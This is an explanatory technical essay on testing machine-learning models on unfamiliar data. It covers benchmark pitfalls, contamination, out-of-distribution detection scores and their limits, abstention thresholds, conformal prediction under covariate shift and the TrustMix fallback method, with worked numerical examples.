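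Koh and colleagues generally use the average score when the test groups are new to the model, and the worst group's score when all the groups appeared in training but in different proportions. A tester can report both, but the worst-group score needs enough examples from each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose between corrected models using validation sets in which most minority groups had only two examples, and the scores overestimated performance on the test data. A model that guesses between two classes gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so among 20 such models, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99%.

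A low score on a new group also has two possible causes. The group may be unfamiliar, or it may be harder. African land use, for example, might be difficult to classify from above even for a model trained only on Africa. Training a model on the new setting and testing it there helps separate the two causes. Shen and colleagues in effect did this on FAID, where the task was to label academic text as human, machine or mixed. Their detector was right 93.7% of the time on familiar subjects and 72.7% on unfamiliar ones. After further training on labelled examples from the unfamiliar setting, it reached 91.5%, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

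That comparison requires labels from the new setting, which are often missing. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe methods that estimate accuracy without labels, for example from the model's confidence or from how often several models agree. Confidence would have badly overestimated the text detector's accuracy. On held-out kinds of writing, its confidence was at least 95% for 99.4% of texts, but only 69% of those answers were right.

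### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes to spread out scores near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. For one set of small photographs and a careful attempt to reproduce it, a line explained 99.5% of the variation between models. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but models that did better on familiar data also did better there, so developers could improve accuracy on shifted data by improving it on familiar data. For a time, this suggested that much of the testing on shifted data might be unnecessary.

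Miller and colleagues also reported a clear exception in tumour classifiers. Those that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, which is chance, to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found cases in which the two accuracies move in opposite directions, reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They give a simple reason. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the new ones, a model that relies more on the background becomes more accurate on the first set and less accurate on the second. They found this inverse pattern in the same tumour data when they took one network at a time and varied how long its final layer trained. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only those trained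 for the full time. Earlier studies had often compared finished models of different designs, which could have hidden the pattern.

Wrong labels can also cause shifted accuracy to fall as familiar accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which region was a misleading clue, and corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. Among models that memorised every label, those with higher familiar accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to rely on incidental details of the example. Each detail may matter little on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them together. In a simplified linear version of the experiment, adding data also added wrong labels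 to memorise, and shifted accuracy fell even as familiar accuracy rose.

Even a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can be a product of averaging. Suppose a new model gains 20 percentage points on a quarter of patients and loses 4 points on the rest. Its average accuracy rises by 2 points, but it is worse for three patients in four. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chest X-rays (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Across models, accuracy on familiar films had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on films from a new hospital system, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of those new films, 77% of the total.

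This result calls for some caution because a computer search picked the subset to make the correlation as low as possible. To guard against a chance finding, the researchers confirmed the result on models that the search had not used, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. It is less clear that a hospital could have identified the affected patients beforehand. The label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference to help much in identifying them.

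The line therefore describes some datasets, and developers have to check whether it holds for theirs. Models' scores on familiar data can also be too close together to show how far apart the models will be on unfamiliar data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trains language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, the advantage of larger models after training was at most 0.026 on familiar experiments but at least 0.104 on unseen ones. For language-model agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six benchmarks, where 1 would mean that they rank the agents in the same order. A buyer who picks the top agent on one benchmark may therefore get one that is mediocre at other work.

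### From benchmarks to field use

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*), O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that researchers should not use benchmark scores to support claims about field use unless conditions are tightly constrained. Such claims assume that test images vary in the same ways as field images. They argue that no finite test set for an open-ended task can cover all the distances, angles, backgrounds and other species that a camera will record. One of their examples is a network trained on over 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on familiar data, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region.

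They want authors to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want papers to link to tools that let readers run a model on their own labelled images. They say that until better benchmarks exist, the only true way to evaluate a model for a deployment is to test it on data from that deployment.

The advice is sound, but the claim that benchmark assumptions almost always fail in general use is too strong if it means that accuracy always falls. Shen and colleagues tested their MAGE detector on HC3, an older collection of ChatGPT answers, and it caught 89.6% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts, a better result than on MAGE itself. Koh and colleagues left several real shifts out of *WILDS* because they caused no appreciable loss of performance. Published benchmarks of this sort therefore make harmful shifts look more common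 than they are, though they don't exaggerate how harmful a shift can be.

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, presented by Zhang, Li and colleagues at the CVPR 2025 computer-vision conference, tested 15 general-purpose models that take both images and text, without any further training. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 named objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with at least 97.9% accuracy. But on tumour slides, where guessing gives 50%, they scored between 45% and 49%, while a specialised system scored 94.8%. Results on images of molecules were also close to chance.

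Zhang and colleagues describe performance on all the medical and molecular datasets as near-random, but they report that Gemini 1.5 scored 57.1% on photographs of skin lesions, where guessing gives 14.3%. A simple classifier trained on the models' visual features did much better than the models themselves, so the features contained more information than their answers suggested. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness was connecting visual features to medical terms. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt often improved the answers.

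These models are several generations old, so their scores are not evidence that current models would fail on the same images. Newer models have matched or exceeded people in some tests of object recognition. But at least some later models still relied on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on images with misleading cues. They got better at images with new misleading cues but worse at ordinary ones. The paper suggests that shortcuts may have contributed to their accuracy on ordinary images before this training.

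A high score from a current model on the old tumour slides would be hard to interpret. The model might be better than earlier ones at handling unfamiliar images, or its developers might have trained it on these slides, which have been public for years. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the earlier models did well on common objects because their training data included such pictures.

### Certifying that a test is new

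To show that a question is new to a model, a tester has to show that the model's training data contained nothing equivalent. Outsiders cannot check this when the developer keeps the data secret. Asking the model to recite the question is a weak substitute, because a model can learn from a document without being able to repeat it.

Contamination can be hard to find even in an open training set. Developers usually look for it by matching strings of text, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead searched by meaning through the data used in the later training of Olmo 3, an open language model. They then trained models on reworded benchmark questions to measure the effect. Scores rose on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that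 were similar but not equivalent did not produce this gain.

If a benchmark's makers publish half of the questions and keep the other half secret, no model can memorise the secret answers. But a model trained on reworded versions of the public half may still do better on the secret half without getting better at the wider task. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong labels or badly chosen questions.

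Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. They may still follow a familiar pattern, as a new school algebra problem does, so a recent date doesn't prove that they require an unfamiliar method. A new test may also be harder or easier than the old one. To tell whether a change in score comes from difficulty or unfamiliarity, testers can give both tests to people, or to models whose training data is known. A new test stops being a test of unfamiliar data once its questions, or reworded copies of them, enter later training data.

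A hospital can test a model by labeling a few hundred of its own unpublished films and counting the model's errors for each ward and machine. It doesn't need to prove that these films are unlike the model's training data. If the model does well because it trained on similar films from elsewhere, that isn't a problem as long as the hospital's future films stay similar.

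## How to detect that an input is unfamiliar

Testing a model on a few hundred of a hospital's own films shows how often it will be wrong there, but not which future films it will misread. A detector checks inputs one at a time and tries to pick out those that differ too much from the training data.

Most detectors compute a score s(x), usually higher for inputs that look more familiar, and compare it with a threshold τ. If s(x) is below τ, the detector flags the input. Otherwise, it lets the model's answer through.

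### Scores from a trained classifier

An image classifier turns a picture into features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, and then turns the features into one number z_k, called a logit, for each class k. Many detection scores use only the logits or the features, so a developer can add a detector to a trained classifier without retraining it.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to its top class:

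s(x) = max_k p(y = k | x), where p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

One method relies on a classifier being less sure of its label when the input belongs to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as still highly competitive, despite the many newer ones.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give the top class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The energy score also takes account of their overall size:

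s(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

This is 12.1 for the first pair and 2.1 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the second. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity.) The score should therefore help when blur has weakened a network's signals, but not when an input produces a strong signal for the wrong class.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. The developer computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. If e(x) is the feature vector of the input, the score is

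s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the class average on the first feature has a squared distance of (10/10)² = 1. An input 3 units away on the second has a squared distance of (3/1)² = 9, so it counts as more unfamiliar even though its ordinary distance from the average is smaller.

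### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, p(x), so it might seem to measure familiarity directly. A developer could train one on familiar images and flag any image to which it gives a low probability density. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

p(unfamiliar | x) / p(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [p(unfamiliar) / p(familiar)]

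The generative model supplies only p(x | familiar). An image can be improbable as a familiar image and even more improbable as an unfamiliar one, so a low p(x | familiar) alone doesn't show that the image is unfamiliar. Le Lan and Dinh proved that recording inputs on a different scale can also change how they rank by density. The ratio of p(x | familiar) to p(x | unfamiliar) avoids both problems, but it requires the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which developers rarely know.

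Li and colleagues give an example in one dimension. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the familiar ones have a mean of 0 and the unfamiliar ones a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86 for telling the two groups apart. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, treats larger inputs as less familiar and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC. The perfect model does worse because it also flags inputs far below 0, which are nearly all familiar.

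In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input can have a higher probability density than every familiar one. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixels, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density is a plain grey square, with every pixel at 0. Its density is about e^500 times that of a typical image, but samples almost never look like it, because far more of the possible images are speckled than plain. A detector based on density would therefore rate the grey square as the most familiar image.

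One response is to check whether an input is typical, for example by comparing the length of its pixel vector with the usual length. This check would flag the grey square, but a check of the average pixel value would not. Li and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one check over the other.

Real generative models are also sensitive to details that have little to do with what a picture shows. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. It was fairly good at detecting that photographs of plants and animals from another collection were unfamiliar, but it failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct the texture images accurately from noisy copies despite never having trained on them, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an image is familiar.

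### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 films arrive at a hospital and 1% of them are unfamiliar. A detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar films and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its 575 alarms are right. It also misses 20 unfamiliar films.

If 10% of the films were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 800 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When 1% of films are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be right.

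Many detectors do worse than this one. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, using ImageNet as the familiar data and three other collections as the unfamiliar data. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, the maximum softmax probability also let through 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. At those rates, the hospital's detector would catch about 34 of the 100 unfamiliar films, and 6% of the films it flagged would be unfamiliar.

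### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve the problem, because the scores do not measure the probability that an input came from a distribution other than that of the training data. Scores based on logits measure how sure the classifier is about which of its labels applies, and scores based on features measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data.

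A classifier's uncertainty about the label can be a misleading sign of unfamiliarity, because it can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure which one to name, even though the photographs are familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about unfamiliar close-ups of striped surfaces as about familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance. A small network trained only on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

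Feature distance fails when the classifier has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks in small photographs with 95% accuracy, and was then shown dogs. Every furry animal in its training set had been a cat, so it could identify cats without learning what distinguishes them from dogs, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

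Li and colleagues used an "oracle" to find out how much of the error comes from overlapping features. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle therefore had information that a real detector lacks. They attributed its remaining error on new images to features that do not distinguish the two groups.

Recomputing the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in feature space that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Suppose the ordinary distance scores 0.75, the version with the best directions scores 0.87 and the oracle scores 0.90. Of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score, 0.10 comes from overlapping features, 0.12 from irrelevant features that obscure the useful ones, and 0.03 from other causes.

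For two of the four classifiers, both vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But a developer cannot simply remove these features in advance, because the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the others.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary through the features of the last layer. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might separate the groups better. Their finding about irrelevant features doesn't depend on the error being irreducible.

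*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings from seven datasets. A linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted to familiar data alone could match it.

That work began with a puzzling AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the training data for both the classifier and the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained both, the AUROC rose to 0.911, which shows that a very poor result can come from a faulty test. This mistake does not seem to be common in standard benchmarks. A check designed to find it raised an alarm on only one of 24 combinations of a classifier and a pair of standard datasets, probably because the two datasets in that combination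 are very hard to tell apart.

### Ensembles, outliers and scale

A detector could use reducible uncertainty instead of total uncertainty, for example by training several networks and flagging the inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To test this, they used a linear layer to classify fixed features as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. Detection got worse as the training set grew.

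This objection does not apply to every model. In Young's example, a million training examples at x = 0 leave the label at x = 1 undetermined, so a model flexible enough to represent both possibilities would stay uncertain there. A single linear layer is more restricted, and enough familiar data determines its answer for every input. Ensembles of large networks fall somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly their shared design leads their members to the same answer.

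Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to training. The network learns to label familiar images correctly and to give every class the same probability for the outliers. When the familiar images were small photographs in ten classes, this improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very unlike the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or re-collected images of the familiar classes. A chest X-ray classifier trained this way might become unsure about films from a new scanner that it could otherwise have read correctly.

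Developers can also add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This method works when a developer can predict roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Adding the logit-based and feature-based scores together helped on texture images but gave no consistent benefit elsewhere.

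Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With the maximum softmax probability and the same 95% threshold, a small ImageNet classifier let through 71% of texture images, while a very large model pretrained on web-scale data let through 48%. But even the largest model had an oracle error above 5% on the hardest set of unfamiliar images. Some of the improvement from pretraining also comes from a kind of contamination. The hardest set is drawn from a larger version of ImageNet, and AUROC jumped for models that had trained on that version. The images belonged to none of the classes these models could predict, but they had appeared in the training data.

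### Flagging errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a detector by how many wrong predictions it stops, because users mostly care whether an answer is right. They report that very good results on unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by those results does not identify the one that catches errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal and notes that it applies even to training data, since a classifier usually gets some of its training examples wrong.

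Part of the criticism by Li and colleagues doesn't apply if the goal is to detect likely errors. When a classifier is unsure which of two objects in a familiar photograph to name, a detector of likely errors may be right to flag the photograph, even though this would be a mistake for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In another of their tests, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the logit-based scores let through at least 95% of new sentence pairs based on image captions. But the task was the same as in training, so letting a pair through did no harm if the model judged it correctly.

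Even when the goal is to detect errors, the scores still fail if the model is confidently wrong, as it was about the dogs it labelled as trucks. Some reasons for detecting unfamiliar inputs also remain. When an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes, every answer is wrong, so an error detector should flag it too. Li and colleagues distinguish such cases from mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, where they would often prefer a model that still works to one that flags the change.

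Researchers working on vision systems that help aircraft land have taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats detectors of unfamiliar inputs as one possible way to catch errors, and evaluates them by how well they predict the model's failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model relies on are absent. This check could reject a prediction even when the image looks normal and the model's output is confident. It could still miss an input that produces the expected features for the wrong reason, as dogs did in the network that had learned to recognize only cats.

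### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a common exception to researchers' general assumption that an unfamiliar input is easier to detect the more it differs from the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many didn't notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

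In their largest experiment, the researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 images that contained no ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested how well detectors flagged images that did contain ink or charts. Detectors were generally better at flagging red ink, which is closer in colour to the reddish lesions, than black, green or purple ink. For the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

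Images with red ink might have differed from the others in other ways. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of the photographs, without changing the charts' texture or position. Most detectors still did better when the chart was the colour of a lesion.

The researchers also changed the object that the network had to examine. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and the unfamiliar images contained a small added square. When the square went from very bright to very dark, AUROC fell by 6.31% on average. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks, AUROC instead fell as the square went from dark to bright, by 4.28%. This is good evidence that the effect of the square's brightness depends on what the network has learned to recognise.

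They tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks. On the real skin images, methods based on features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the ink or chart was unlike a lesion in colour, while methods based on the classifier's confidence lost 1.5 points. Some feature-based methods still performed better despite the larger loss. On colour charts unlike lesions, seven of the 17 feature-based methods scored above 0.9, while none of the 13 confidence-based methods reached 0.77. These figures use the best configuration of each method, which a hospital could not have identified without unfamiliar images to test on.

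One possible cause is that the Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences in directions where the features of familiar images already vary a lot, and differences in colour lay mostly in those directions. The researchers used the colour charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour. Removing these directions narrowed the gap for several methods and also helped with ink. Varying the colours of training images at random gave inconsistent results, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

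The missed images matter because the classifier also did worse on them. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower on those with black ink. Across ink colours, the fall in accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink.

### When detection can be learned

A better algorithm may not fix all of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can succeed in every situation, where a situation is a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation under consideration.

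One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same to a detector. Suppose a detector can measure only whether a film is dark, and that half of familiar films and all unfamiliar films are dark. If fewer than a third of incoming films are unfamiliar, the detector makes the fewest mistakes by treating dark films as familiar. If more than a third are unfamiliar, it should flag them. No amount of training data can determine which rule is right, because the training data contains only familiar films and gives no information about the share of incoming films that are unfamiliar.

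Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. However many familiar examples a developer has collected, an input unlike all of them could be unfamiliar or could belong to a familiar kind that the developer has not yet sampled. Fang and colleagues proved that for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits when success is measured by AUROC.

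*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even under a weaker definition of learning. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance r from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within r of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region.

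This helps explain why detectors work well on images that are very different from the familiar ones and badly on similar ones. It also explains why the detector failed on the dogs, since photographs of dogs and cats may be clearly separate, but the network's features for them were not, and a detector using those features couldn't reliably tell them apart. The proofs allow for a good detector at a particular hospital, but they show that its developers have to assume something about the unfamiliar films and can't check that assumption using familiar films alone.

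### Internal features of a language model

*At the Edge of Understanding* looks for unfamiliar text in the internal activity of a language model. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activations from a small selection of features in a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations at one point in a text, the autoencoder computes feature strengths z and rebuilds h as Dz, where D is the dictionary. The score is

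F = ‖h − Dz‖² / m + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

where m is the median reconstruction error in training and p_i is the share of training examples in which feature i was active. The first term is large when the dictionary cannot rebuild the activations well. The second is large when rare features are active. A feature that is active half the time has a weight of 0, while one that is active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6. The paper calls this an energy score, but it has little in common with the energy score for classifiers, and here a higher number means less familiar.

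The researchers tested the score on their small model trained on children's stories without typos. The average score was 527.9 on the stories, 558.0 on modern poetry, 568.7 on stories with typos in half the words and 600.4 on Shakespeare. When 20% of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with the scores for clean stories. At that level, the score also had almost no correlation with the Mahalanobis distance or the entropy of the model's predictions. That could mean that the score reflects something the other two don't, or that some of these measures are mostly noise when the change is small.

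Such a score is harder to interpret for a large model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used an autoencoder trained on a million chat conversations, not on Llama's training data. A high score therefore shows that a text is unlike those chats, but Llama may have trained on many texts like it.

### Choosing a threshold

The same paper reports how its detector performs at several thresholds when 80% of words contain typos. Each threshold is a number of standard deviations above the average score of familiar text. The table applies the paper's detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 texts, 100 of them unfamiliar.

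| Standard deviations above average | Familiar texts flagged | Unfamiliar texts caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,465 | 100 | 6% |
| 2 | 228 | 99.8 | 30% |
| 2.5 | 89 | 98.2 | 52% |
| 3 | 20 | 88.6 | 82% |

*At the Edge of Understanding* measured overall accuracy with familiar and unfamiliar texts counting equally, and a threshold of 2 standard deviations was the most accurate. When only 1% of texts are unfamiliar, 3 standard deviations gives the fewest mistakes. The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an unfamiliar text is as bad as ten false alarms, 2.5 is the best of these four thresholds. If it is as bad as a hundred, 2 is slightly better.

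A developer who has only familiar data can still control false alarms. To flag about 1% of familiar films, a hospital could score 1,000 of them and set the threshold so that the ten most unusual fall below it. The model should not have trained on these films, since training examples may look more familiar than new films of the same kind. The estimate is rough because so few films determine the threshold, and it becomes outdated if ordinary films change. To estimate how many unfamiliar films the detector will catch, the hospital also needs examples of the kinds it is worried about, such as films from another scanner or of another part of the body.

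A system can also set separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence, and accept an answer only if the input passes both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that this made classifiers more reliable than a single score did on a standard image benchmark. The familiarity score helped considerably on inputs very different from the training data but added little on closely related ones. Their main measure uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. A hospital without labelled examples of unfamiliar films could not find that pair and would probably see a smaller benefit.

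## Whether to answer, abstain or adapt

When a detector flags a film, the hospital can use the classifier's answer anyway, abstain by passing the film to a radiologist, or adapt the classifier to handle such films.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

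p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than c/(1 + c). The system should therefore answer only when p exceeds 0.75 if a wrong answer loses 3 points, or 0.99 if it loses 99.

Abstaining usually carries a penalty too, because somebody else has to deal with the case. If the penalty is *a* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and a penalty of 0.2 for a radiologist's time, the threshold is 0.70.

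The rule requires the true probability of being right, but a classifier outputs only its confidence. Suppose that confidence is 0.9 for each film in a group. If the classifier is calibrated, each answer earns 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average. If a shift has reduced its accuracy on these films to 60%, each answer earns an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points. A system that follows the rule will keep answering, because the confidence of 0.9 is still above the 0.75 threshold.

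A hospital with its own labelled films can use them to check how often the classifier is right, and it should check each level of confidence separately. Suppose answers with confidence above 0.9 are right 95% of the time, and an equal number with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 70% of the time. The hospital would do better to abstain on the second group, even though the combined accuracy of 82.5% looks good enough.

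### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and controls how often the set leaves out the right answer. The usual version starts with n labelled films that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set. Each film gets a score

sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

which is high if the classifier gave the true label a low probability. To include the right answer 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q. With 99 films, that is the 90th score. The set for a new film then contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

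If q is 0.7, a label is included only if its probability is at least 0.3. A film with a 90% probability of pneumonia gets the single label "pneumonia". A film with a 60% probability gets both labels, so it goes to a radiologist.

The method assumes that the 99 calibration films and the new film are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the 100 films is equally likely. The new film's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. This 90% chance holds even for a bad classifier, though more of its sets will contain both labels.

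The 90% is an average over all films, so a hospital that acts only on single labels may overestimate their accuracy. A set with both labels always contains the right answer. If half of the films get both labels, all the errors fall in the other half, and the single labels are right only 80% of the time. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can also differ between groups. If one film in ten is taken at the bedside, coverage could be 95% on ordinary films and 45% on bedside films and still average 90%.

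At a new hospital where half of the films are taken at the bedside, coverage would fall to 70%. The new films are not exchangeable with the calibration films, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the coverage guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed. Bedside films have risen from 10% to 50% of the total, so each one in the calibration set counts 5 times. Ordinary films have fallen from 90% to 50%, so each counts 0.56 times. The new film is assigned the worst possible score, and the cut-off becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

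This also helps the system abstain on rare kinds of film. If 99 calibration films each have a weight of 1 and the new film belongs to a rare kind with a weight of 20, the new film holds 17% of the total weight. The calibration films hold only the other 83%, so no cut-off can cover 90%, and the system abstains because the set contains every label. But the developer has to know the weights, and the method cannot correct for a change in what the radiologists count as pneumonia.

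### Moving gradually to a fallback

A system can also rely less on its model as inputs become less familiar. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, describe a way of doing this that leaves the trained model unchanged. They measure an input's distance D(x) from the training data, normally with the Mahalanobis distance, and mix two predictions:

p(y|x) = T(x)·p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x))·p₀(y|x)

Here p_f is the model's prediction and p₀ is a fallback that the developer chooses. T(x) is a trust weight between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from D(x). That network's connection weights are all positive, so trust can never rise with distance, and it approaches 0 for inputs far enough away.

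Developers who know how the world behaves outside the training data can build that knowledge into the fallback. When the model predicts a number, the default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on its training data. Suppose a model predicts 40°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the fallback has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 6°C, and the trust weight is 0.75. The mixture has a mean of 35°C and a standard deviation of 9.3°C. It is less certain than either prediction because their means are 20°C apart.

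For classification, TrustMix mixes logits, because mixing probabilities gave much worse results on familiar images. This example mixes probabilities instead, because they make the effect on a decision easier to see. If a classifier gives pneumonia a 95% probability, the fallback probability is 34% and the trust weight is 0.6, the mixture is about 71%. That is below the 75% threshold, so the film goes to a radiologist.

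Ziomek and colleagues fit the trust weight on held-out data from the training distribution, without any unfamiliar examples. Some of these held-out examples lie further out than others, and the model's errors on the more distant ones indicate how quickly trust should fall with distance. In tests on two datasets, removing the most distant held-out examples usually hurt performance on shifted data much more than removing the same number at random.

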